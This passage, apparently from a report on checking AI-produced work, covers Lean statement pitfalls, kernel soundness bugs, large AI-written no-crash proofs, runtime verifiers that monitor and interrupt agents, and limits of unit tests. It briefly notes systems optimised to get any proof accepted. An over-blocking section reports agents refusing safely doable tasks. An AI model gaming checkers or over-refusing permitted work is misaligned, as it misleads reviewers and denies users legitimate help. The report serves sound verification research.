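Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem. His Lean statement reads, in words, "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ". It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because compiling shows only that a statement is well formed.

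Anyone attempting a proof would discover this mistake, since a false statement has none. A mistake that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous. If the statement covered only cases where *a* and *b* are equal and positive, it would be true and far easier to prove than Fermat's theorem. The kernel would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice the restriction.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts check Mathlib carefully, but it doesn't yet contain all the definitions the conjecture needs. The company Axiom Math has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its statement means.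 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the existence of the proof to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because many errors in the definitions would make the theorem false and so unprovable, but a proof would not rule out errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

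A valid formal proof can accompany a claim that it doesn't support, as in some of OpenAI's papers. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, about 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the files covered the main theorems, and Buzzard has no reason to expect the papers to fail the remaining checks. Still, someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could wrongly conclude that its main theorem had been formally verified.

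The safest arrangement is to fix the statement before the model starts work and keep it where the model can't change it. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a template that keeps theorem statements in a separate folder. Two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, then check that the submitted proofs establish those statements and not altered versions. A related registry lets human experts sign off on the statements. Getting a correct statement was easier when Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, because Mathlib already contained one. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a comparator confirmed that the agents had proved that statement.

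Compiling a formal proof can require more memory than an ordinary computer has. Anthropic's Fermat proof has about 13 million lines, and Buzzard's machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can execute programs that delete files or do other damage.

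A build can also succeed without checking the theorem, because a Lean project may contain files that the build process never opens. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore includes checking that the build covers the file that proves the main theorem. The project should also record which version of Lean it uses. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit in which two of 26 Lean files behind the website's own claims no longer compiled under the latest release.

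### Reading an axiom listing

An axiom is a statement that a proof assumes without proving. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a definition groups them together, and `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an object from any collection known to be nonempty. Users can add their own axioms, and one false axiom can make every statement provable. Lean's *Axioms* explains that the system tracks which axioms each proof depends on so that people can audit them.

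The command `#print axioms` displays this list for a given theorem. It also reveals unfinished work, because `sorry` depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that this exposes a missing step even deep inside a long proof. If the main theorem relies on a lemma that relies on another lemma with a `sorry`, `sorryAx` appears in the main theorem's list.

A project can turn this into a simple acceptance rule. L4YAML, a Lean project for the YAML data format at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, follows the lab's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, which permits only the three standard axioms, bans `sorry`, and requires a proof that every function eventually stops. An additional axiom isn't always an error, since a mathematician may want to know what follows from an unproved conjecture. Anyone reporting such a result should make clear that it depends on the conjecture.

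The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even when the file doesn't. In the audit of 26 files, Artificial Wasteland found eight theorems that came to depend on `Classical.choice` under a newer version of Lean, because the library proved a routine fact differently. The meaning of the theorems had not changed. An automatic check should therefore compare the list with the permitted axioms rather than with the previous list.

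The audit also gives a rough idea of where problems tend to occur. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, so the proofs were fine. But 13 statements on the website were stronger than what the files proved, so they failed the first question. The sample is small and comes from one site, but the result fits the pattern in OpenAI's papers, where the gap was also between the claim and the formal statement.

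### Independent kernels and the 2026 soundness bugs

Every Lean proof relies on the kernel, so a kernel bug could let through a false theorem. Checking the proof with a second, separately written kernel reduces this risk. According to slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Anthropic checked its Fermat proof with nanoda, an independent kernel, and the machine-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through six checkers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that nobody can explain why it works. People can accept such a proof without reading it because they only need to understand the statement, which is far shorter.

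In July 2026 a serious bug in Lean's kernel tested these safeguards. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in which skybrian excerpts the developers' account, describes what happened. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, produced with the help of AI. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts a proof of "False" can be made to accept any theorem. The developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report and published their account on August 1.

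The kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of nested data type. Neither the compiler nor the axiom listing gave any warning, and Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes that a proof could exploit the bug even when a reviewer used the comparator. The nanoda kernel didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. By then a fix for nanoda's bug had only just come out.

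The episode cast doubt on proofs that only an unrepaired kernel had accepted, especially those from someone with a reason to cheat or from a system optimized to get anything accepted. Reviewers can resolve this doubt by rechecking an existing proof with the repaired kernel, although this takes considerable computing power when the proof has millions of lines.

A later bug showed that separately written kernels can share a mistake. According to Lean's notes on the fix, nanoda also accepted the bogus proof, though the developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it. Agreement between two kernels is good evidence, but a reviewer can't multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent. For a high-stakes result, it makes sense to use several kernels, keep them up to date, and store the proof so that future versions can recheck it.

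### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

Formal verification used to take years of expert work, so few software projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a much larger effort by Anthropic and the company Theorem. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test needs an entry point, a small program that passes each input to the library being tested.

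The team turned these existing tests into specifications. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but a proof can cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the same property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code and expected always to hold). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

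The proofs concern compiled programs rather than source code. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and if it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code no longer describes what runs. The team avoided this problem by working with RISC-V, a processor instruction set that is fairly easy to model.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, including some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines of proof per instruction. The proofs are too long for a person to review, but nobody needs to review them if the specification and the model of the computer are right.

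Attempts at a proof also uncovered bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of reserved memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where a library needed a fix, the no-crash proof covers only the repaired code, not older copies already in use.

The guarantee has several limits. It covers only the chosen entry points, and a library may have other functions that no fuzz test reaches. It assumes each program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a simplified model of Linux. The team could not prove the property for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those as well. The property is also fairly weak. A decompression function that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it could pass for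 the same reason as the sorting function that returns an empty list. The team went further with zlib, a compression format, and used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation matches the published standard.

A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first of its kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but most desktop computers and servers use it.

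### A bug underneath verified code

Verified software still depends on whatever lies outside its proof. lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it attack the code with standard bug-finding tools.

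Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the software more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code. But they crashed the part that reads ZIP archives, which tried to reserve as much memory as the file size given in the archive, without checking whether that size was plausible. The agents that wrote the library had proved no theorems about this part.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program tried to allocate an extremely large array, the computed memory size exceeded the largest number the runtime could hold and wrapped around to a small one. The runtime then reserved far too little memory, and the incoming data overflowed it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

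The theorem about lean-zip remained true because it describes functions as Lean defines them, with arrays that always work. The program users run also contains C++ code from the runtime. A proof about the whole compiled program would have covered that code and had to deal with the faulty calculation. Such a proof still depends on assumptions about the processor and the operating system, and a buyer of verified software should ask for a list of these assumptions.

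### Whether a formal proof vouches for the written one

People who want to know whether a proof in ordinary mathematical prose is correct often ask a model to translate it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful translation need not show that the original proof is correct, because the model's task is to produce something that Lean accepts, and it may depart from the original proof to do so.

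Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression gives 1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The resulting Lean proof was valid, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

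They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order *m* using the derivatives of another function *F* up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result, and its proof sums a different series. The Lean version of a bound on the effect of pressure also contains a quantity that is absent from the paper, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

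Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The extra derivative doesn't affect the final result, because *F* has derivatives of every order. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger lemma in other work, since the Lean code doesn't support that lemma.

The researchers also prove that no program can faithfully translate every piece of mathematical prose, because ordinary language is ambiguous. This doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular text. Similarly, no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but L4YAML contains a proof that each of its functions does.

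A protocol should therefore depend on what the user will rely on. Someone who needs only the theorem can accept the formal proof and ignore the prose, but someone who needs the written argument, such as a teacher marking a student's work, has to check each step separately. As *FaithSieve* (2026) explains, if a student derives *b* from *a* and then *c* from *b*, a formal proof that *a* implies *c* doesn't show that either step was valid. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) presents PISTIS, a system that divides a written proof into segments and translates each one while keeping the original structure. It also has to fill in steps that Lean requires but a human reader would find obvious. The researchers demonstrate it on Euclidean geometry, where proofs have a fairly regular form.

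Translating a proof from ordinary language into formal language makes the whole check much less reliable than the kernel. *LeanSide* (2026) tests a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs in its user studies to be fully correct. The system marked 11 of these as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27 percent. A teacher using it would need to read the rejected proofs before telling students that their work was wrong.

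## Checking steps by program while the model is still reasoning

Most work that people give to AI models is never expressed in a formal language, but an ordinary program can often check parts of it. For example, a program that has the layout of a maze can detect a move through a wall, if something first converts the move into data. *interwhen*, a system that Bhat and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and three universities, runs such checks while the model is still reasoning and interrupts it when a check fails. Catching a mistake early saves the work of building on it and can stop an AI agent before it does something irreversible.

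### Extract, verify, intervene

Before the system runs, someone supplies the verifiers, which are small programs, and a prompt that asks for the values they need. The procedure then has five parts:

1. **Choose the polling points.** In the puzzle experiments, the system polls the model after every 40 paragraph breaks in its reasoning. With an agent, it polls at each tool call and each result.
2. **Extract the state.** The system forks the model, which means that it copies the text so far into a second run of the same model and asks that copy to report the current state. The original run continues and never sees the question.
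3. **Verify.** The relevant programs check the reported state in parallel with the original run. Each returns true, false or unknown.
4. **Intervene.** If no program returns false, nothing happens. If one does, the system stops the model, deletes everything it wrote after the fork, adds feedback and lets it resume from there.
5. **Abstain.** The system allows five corrections. If it finds another violation after that, it returns "No solution".

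Some actions, such as issuing a refund, have to be checked before they run, because deleting the model's text afterward doesn't undo them. Microsoft Research's *Introducing Interwhen* limits parallel checking to reversible tool calls. Any call that would change a record has to wait for the check's result.

In an earlier version of the system, Bhat and colleagues prompted the model to write its reasoning in a format that a parser could read, instead of using forks. That design is simpler, but it restricts how the model sets out its work. Forking avoids this restriction, but it uses extra tokens and relies on the copy's report.

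An "unknown" verdict is harmless halfway through a trace, since a half-finished solution can't satisfy every rule. But *interwhen* guarantees only that no verifier rejected the final answer, so an answer that still has an "unknown" verdict may break a rule. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), which uses a similar three-way verdict for plans, warns that counting unknowns as valid can overstate a system's reliability. A cautious designer would require a "true" verdict on every essential rule before releasing the answer.

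### One problem from start to finish

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 1, 5, 5 and 5, and the model writes 5 × 5 − 1 = 24. The arithmetic is right, but the expression leaves out one of the 5s.

At the next polling point, the system copies the trace, ends the reasoning in the copy and adds "The expression that I found till now is", followed by an opening brace. The model continues the copy with 5 × 5 − 1, in about 20 tokens. A Python function checks the numbers and the total, and returns false because a 5 is missing.

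Meanwhile, the original run has started writing its answer. The system deletes that text and inserts feedback that explains what is wrong with the expression and rules out trying it again. The feedback is in the first person, as though the model had noticed the mistake itself. The model resumes and eventually reaches 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5). The next fork reports this expression, and the function confirms that 1 ÷ 5 is 0.2, that 5 − 0.2 is 4.8, and that 5 × 4.8 is 24. Since the expression is also a complete answer, the system tells the model that the expression has passed and should be the final answer.

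Reasoning models often keep generating text long after they have found a solution, so stopping early can save more tokens than the forks use. On this game, Bhat and colleagues found that single runs with checking used 62 percent of the tokens of unchecked runs, and accuracy rose from 95.0 to 97.2 percent.

The state is longer in a maze, where the copy fills in a form with the start, the exit, each move and a running count of turns. A program then compares every entry with the grid. To see whether the feedback helped, the researchers replayed saved maze traces with and without it and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The first piece of feedback raised the average probability from 0.40 to 0.88. Of the 281 traces that received feedback, only 78 received it at least twice and 24 at least five times.

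### Final-answer checks and tree search

An alternative is to let the model finish and then check the answer. In LLM-Modulo, the version proposed in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a complete plan, and critics outside the model examine it. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, and soft critics assess matters such as style. If the plan fails a hard critic's test, the model tries again, with feedback that ranges from only reporting the failure to listing every fault.

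The framework is sound as long as its hard critics are sound, even if the model is weak. Whether it finds an answer depends on the model's proposals. In early experiments on a block-stacking task, it found a correct plan within 15 rounds for 82 percent of problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, the figure was only about 10 percent, because the model rarely proposed anything plausible. The critics still accepted no incorrect plans. The paper's broader claim that language models can't plan or check plans rests on models from 2024 and earlier, but its argument about critics doesn't depend on that claim.

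Kambhampati is also an author of the *interwhen* paper, which calls its approach LLM-Process-Modulo. Its verifier checks steps in the reasoning rather than only the final answer. If a maze question is multiple choice, the final answer is a single letter, and a program can do little to check it without solving the maze, but the reasoning contains moves that a program can test one by one. Final-answer checking needs no extractor, so it is the better choice when the answer can be checked exactly and nothing irreversible happens before the model reaches it.

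Tree search also examines partial work, but it explores several continuations at once. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, the model proposes next steps, scores them and continues from the best. Bhat and colleagues compared this method with *interwhen* and found that Tree of Thoughts used roughly 7 to 18 times as many tokens as an unchecked run. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about which person lives in which house, Tree of Thoughts scored 17 percent, compared with 96 percent for the unchecked model.

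This implementation's poor result is weak evidence against tree search, because the model scored its own steps, using labels from "sure" to "impossible", and gave almost every step on the coding tasks the same label. A tree search with an exact step verifier might do much better. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly argue that any guarantee in the original method's Game of 24 results comes from the program that checks the arithmetic rather than from the tree search.

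### Getting the state out of the trace

The error counts given earlier cover the parser for tool calls and the forks in the maze experiments. Bhat and colleagues use a model with 3 billion parameters to find values in a customer's messages, and it made no errors on 398 values. Replacing it with the much larger GPT-5.4 changed the success rate on telecoms tasks by 0.02 percentage points, so copying out a phone number doesn't seem to need a strong model.

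Reasoning is harder to read because it contains assumptions, like "Put Ben second" in the self-correcting race trace. If the copy reports an assumption as settled, the verifier will interrupt sound reasoning. The ZebraLogic prompt guards against this by asking for the assignments "that I'm sure of". The error counts for mazes don't show how well such wording works, since a position in a maze is usually less tentative than an assumption in a logic puzzle.

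### Generating verifiers from a written policy

A maze needs only a few rules, which a programmer can write by hand, but a company's policy for its customer-service agents may contain dozens. Bhat and colleagues give the policy, a description of the task and a list of the agent's tools to a strong language model (Claude Opus 4.7). The model writes a verifier for each rule and a map of which verifiers to run at which points. It does this once, before the agent starts work. For the telecoms policy, this cost about $2.

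A language model can make mistakes in this code, so the researchers also tested a version with proofs. In Lean, the model writes a specification of the rule, a program that checks it, and a proof that the two agree. Here is a simplified example for a shop's rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, with each payment method represented by a number.

```
def ValidRefund (target source : Nat) (giftCards : List Nat) : Prop :=
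  target = source ∨ target ∈ giftCards

def validRefundBool (target source : Nat) (giftCards : List Nat) : Bool :=
  target == source || decide (target ∈ giftCards)

theorem validRefundBool_iff (target source : Nat) (giftCards : List Nat) :
    validRefundBool target source giftCards = true ↔
      ValidRefund target source giftCards := by
  simp [validRefundBool, ValidRefund]
```

The first definition is the specification and the second is the program that runs. The theorem states that the program accepts a refund exactly when the specification allows it. Once Lean's kernel has accepted the proof, nobody needs to review the program. This saves little work for a rule this short, but it saves more when a condition that takes one line to state needs a long program to check it.

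The proof leaves four things for people to check:

- **The specification.** If the model had forgotten gift cards in both definitions, the proof would still go through, and the verifier would block legitimate refunds.
- **The values.** The theorem is about whatever numbers the program receives. If the extractor confuses two payment methods, the verdict is about the wrong refund.
- **The map.** A correct verifier does nothing if the system doesn't call it. The map might list cancelled orders and omit returned ones, for example.
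- **The policy.** The shop may follow rules that nobody wrote down.

A person compared all 20 rules of the telecoms policy with their specifications and found no mismatches. With Lean verifiers, whose proofs replaced some human review, the agent completed 84 percent of the telecoms tasks, compared with 88 percent with Python verifiers that people had validated by hand.

### When false alarms make checking harmful

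An interruption can do damage, because a model that was on the right track may abandon it. Bhat and colleagues analyse this with a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. At every step the trace is either compliant, meaning that it breaks no rule, or non-compliant. Without checking, a compliant trace goes wrong with probability *δ*, and a non-compliant one recovers with probability *γ*. If *q* is the probability that the trace is compliant now, the probability after one more step is

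(1 − *δ*)*q* + *γ*(1 − *q*).

Over many steps, the probability of compliance, *q*, settles where as much probability leaves the compliant state as enters it, so *δq* = *γ*(1 − *q*) and *q* = *γ* / (*δ* + *γ*). With an error rate *δ* of 0.05 and a recovery rate *γ* of 0.10, long-run compliance is 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.667.

Checking adds four quantities:

- *β′* is the share of compliant states that the verifier leaves alone.
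- *β* is the share of violations that it catches.
- *φ*<sub>safe</sub> is the probability that a compliant trace stays compliant after mistaken feedback.
- *φ*<sub>fix</sub> is the probability that feedback repairs a real violation.

A compliant trace now stays compliant with probability *a* = *β′*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *β′*)*φ*<sub>safe</sub>. A non-compliant one returns to compliance with probability *b* = *βφ*<sub>fix</sub> + (1 − *β*)*γ*. Long-run compliance is *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*).

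The table compares no checking with two hypothetical verifiers. Both catch 90 percent of violations. The first passes 98 percent of compliant states, and its feedback preserves compliance 90 percent of the time and repairs violations 60 percent of the time. For the second, the three figures are 70, 50 and 30 percent.

| | Stays compliant (*a*) | Returns to compliance (*b*) | Long-run compliance |
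|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.667 |
| Few false alarms | 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.949 | 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.601 = 0.915 |
| Many false alarms | 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.815 | 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.465 = 0.602 |

The second verifier nearly triples the rate of recovery, but it lowers long-run compliance because it raises the rate at which a compliant trace goes wrong from 5 to 18.5 percent of steps. If the same verifier raised no false alarms, long-run compliance would be about 0.85. If it gave the same feedback but wrongly flagged 20 percent of compliant states, long-run compliance would be the same as with no verifier.

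By the first theorem, if *γ* and *δ* are both positive, checking does at least as well as the unaided model in the long run if and only if *γ*/*δ* ≤ *b*/(1 − *a*). In the example, the left side is 2, and the right side is about 10.8 for the first verifier and 1.5 for the second. If the unaided model never recovers from an error, the left side is 0 and checking can't reduce long-run compliance.

The second theorem covers traces of any length. It assumes that, without feedback, a compliant trace is at least as likely to stay compliant as a non-compliant one is to recover, and that feedback repairs violations at least as often as the model does alone. Under these assumptions, checking never lowers compliance at any step if either the verifier raises no false alarms or mistaken feedback is no more disruptive than an ordinary step. The first verifier in the table fails this last condition, because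 its mistaken feedback preserves compliance 90 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for an ordinary step. With this verifier, compliance is 94.9 percent after one step and 92.9 percent after two, compared with 95.0 and 90.8 percent without checking. For systems with frequent false alarms, the researchers suggest milder feedback, such as asking the model to consider a suggestion if appropriate.

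### How realistic the Markov model is

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) use the same kind of chain for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. They also show that the distance from the long-run value shrinks by a constant factor at each step. In the example, this factor is 0.85 without checking and about 0.40 with the first verifier. After ten steps the unchecked trace is still at 73 percent, so the long-run figure is too low for short tasks.

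The repair rate of 60 percent may be too high. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their multiple-choice answers with guidance on which were wrong. They corrected between 17 and 37 percent of the wrong answers, while random guessing would have corrected 33 percent. At these repair rates, with everything else unchanged, the first verifier's long-run compliance would be between 0.76 and 0.87, which is still better than no checking. The maze replays suggest that feedback naming the broken rule may work better than feedback saying only that an answer is wrong.

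The risk from false alarms also grows as models improve, because more of their work is already right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, studies a single round of revision that corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *γ* of the right ones (*γ* has a different meaning here). If a fraction *p* of the answers were right beforehand, accuracy changes by (1 − *p*)*c* − *pγ*. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) derives the same formula. For revision to raise accuracy, *c* must be more than 3 times *γ* if 75 percent of the answers were right beforehand, and more than 19 times *γ* if 95 percent were.

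These rates can also change with the prompt. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, the first model broke 100. A team that changes the wording of its feedback should therefore measure the rates again.

Bhat and colleagues estimated their own parameters for the chain from two telecoms rules whose compliance can be fully determined from logs. The unaided agent broke a rule with probability 0.45 per step and never recovered. The verifier made no errors, and its feedback always worked. With these values, the chain predicts long-run compliance of 0 without checking and 0.69 with it, whereas measured compliance was 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers claim only that the chain predicts the right direction. It can't reproduce a score of 1.00 at any step after the start, probably because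 it counts every violation as it occurs, while the real system can block a bad action before it takes effect. It also has no state for abstention. The chain is useful for showing how false alarms do harm, but not for forecasting a compliance rate.

### Results on puzzles and code

Bhat and colleagues compared checking during the reasoning with checking the final answer, using the same verifiers and up to four attempts per problem. The model was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight reasoning model. SpatialMap problems are about the relative positions of places on a map. Token use is a percentage of the tokens used by an unchecked run.

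| Benchmark | Accuracy, no checks | Accuracy, final-answer checks | Accuracy, checks during reasoning | Tokens, final-answer checks | Tokens, checks during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 106% | 69% |
| Maze | 88.5% | 88.8% | 97.9% | 100% | 133% |
| SpatialMap | 74.7% | 74.8% | 85.3% | 100% | 154% |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 79.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 145% | 117% |
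| Verina, writing code | 56.1% | 64.0% | 76.5% | 216% | 226% |
| Verina, writing specifications | 25.4% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 270% | 279% |

In the maze and SpatialMap rows, final-answer checking used almost exactly as many tokens as no checking, so it must have rejected almost nothing. The gap between it and checking during the reasoning therefore shows only that intermediate states can reveal errors that a weak answer check misses. In the Game of 24, where the answer check is exact, both methods reach the same accuracy, and checking during the reasoning uses about a third fewer tokens.

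The Verina rows have a different explanation. The verifier only checks that the Lean code compiles, and the researchers report that the model had more trouble with syntax than with the logic of the problems. The model fixed many of its syntax mistakes after receiving compiler errors during its reasoning. The final-answer version reruns the model until its code compiles, apparently without showing it the errors, so part of the gap may come from the feedback rather than from checking earlier.

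The puzzles are also unusual because a conventional program could solve them outright. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that using such a solver, where one exists, can take orders of magnitude less computation. The puzzle results are best read as a test of the mechanism, whose practical value depends on tasks where a program can recognise a mistake but can't solve the task itself.

The token figures include forks, feedback, deleted text and retries, but not the tokens used by the small extraction model. Because their experiments shared servers, the researchers didn't measure running time, so their statement that checking adds no delay to a correct trace is based on the design. They give no error bars for the accuracy figures.

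### What a faithful verifier still misses

The telecoms experiment used 114 customer-service tasks. In the main setting, the agent had all the tools and received the customer's information at the start. The researchers added verifiers from three sources: the written policy, traces from ten training tasks, and the customer's request. For the customer's request, a small model lists the tool calls it requires, and the system checks that the agent has made them before it finishes.

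| Source of the verifiers | Tasks completed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 100% |
| Request only | 39% | 112% |
| Policy only | 42% | 117% |
| Policy and traces | 71% | 97% |
| Policy, traces and request | 88% | 97% |

With policy verifiers alone, the agent still failed 58 percent of the tasks. Mistranslation probably doesn't explain this, since the human reviewer found that every specification matched its rule. The policy itself was incomplete. It defined what the agent was allowed to do, but an agent can obey every prohibition and still not solve the customer's problem. The missing rule about adding exactly 2 GB of data was one such gap. A proof that each verifier matches its specification would not have revealed it, because such a proof doesn't check whether the policy is complete.

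The ten traces helped because they came from tasks with known outcomes. When a run failed without breaking any written rule, someone could work out which rule was missing. The researchers added the missing rules to the policy, regenerated the verifiers without editing the code by hand, and tested them on different tasks. Some of these rules may reflect the benchmark's own expectations, so a company may not see the same jump from 42 to 71 percent. It can still use the method by running the agent on a few past cases and studying the failures its verifiers missed.

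The full set of verifiers also helped models whose traces the researchers had not studied. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 47 to 84 percent and GPT-5.4 Mini from 72 to 95. The gains were smaller when a simulated customer had to carry out some of the steps, with Qwen3-30B rising from 25 to 55 percent. On VitaBench, a set of travel-booking tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0 to 57.7 percent, which could be chance, since there are no error bars.

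### Over-blocking

The vague warning about "necessary" information came from AgentSafetyBench, a benchmark of tasks that can lead an agent into unsafe actions. It lists ways agents go wrong, such as ignoring "implicit or potential risks", instead of giving a detailed policy. A language model had to turn this list into rules about which tools to block and which calls must come first. The model was given only the tools in one version, and the user's request as well in the other.

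| Verifiers | Safety score | Helpfulness on tasks that can be done safely | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 98.2% | 100% |
| General rules | 58.3% | 95.4% | 107% |
| General rules and rules for each request | 72.3% | 89.3% | 132% |

Whenever safety improved, the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely. The prompt for the request-specific rules probably contributed, because it presents finding tools to block as the model's main job, although it also includes a warning against rules that would stop genuine requests.

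Whether preventing unsafe actions justifies the unnecessary refusals depends on what the agent can do. A hospital might accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one wrong prescription, while a shop whose agent only answers questions about opening hours would gain little from them. The safety score alone isn't enough to judge this, because an agent that refused every request could score well. Bhat and colleagues report helpfulness separately for safe and unsafe tasks, so readers can see the effect on each. On the unsafe tasks, where lower is better, helpfulness fell from 72 to 59 percent with the full set of rules, so the agent still often helped when it should have refused.

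## Accepting code on the strength of tests

Most software has no formal specification, and few teams write a verifier for every rule their code must follow, so they rely on tests. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A pass shows that the code behaved correctly on those inputs, in the environment where the test ran. Any conclusion about other inputs is an inference, and its strength depends on how the tests were chosen.

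### A function that passes eight tests

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the length of the longest run of equal neighbours in a list, and 0 for an empty list. The model writes this in Python:

```
def longest_run(items):
    best = current = 1
    for i in range(1, len(items)):
        if items[i] == items[i - 1]:
            current += 1
        else:
            current = 1
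        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

Each of the user's eight unit tests calls the function on one input and compares the result with an expected value. The last row of the table shows an input the user didn't think to test.

| Input | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| [7] | 1 | 1 |
| [7, 7] | 2 | 2 |
| [7, 8] | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 2, 2, 3] | 3 | 3 |
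| [4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 4] | 3 | 3 |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | 4 | 4 |
| [] (untested) | 0 | 1 |

The function is wrong for the empty list, even though the eight tests run every line of it. A coverage tool, which records how much of a program the tests run, would therefore report 100 percent.

A property-based test states something that should be true for every input and leaves the choice of inputs to a program. In this case, a run can't be longer than the list that contains it:

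```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 3)))
def test_run_fits_in_list(items):
    assert 0 <= longest_run(items) <= len(items)
```

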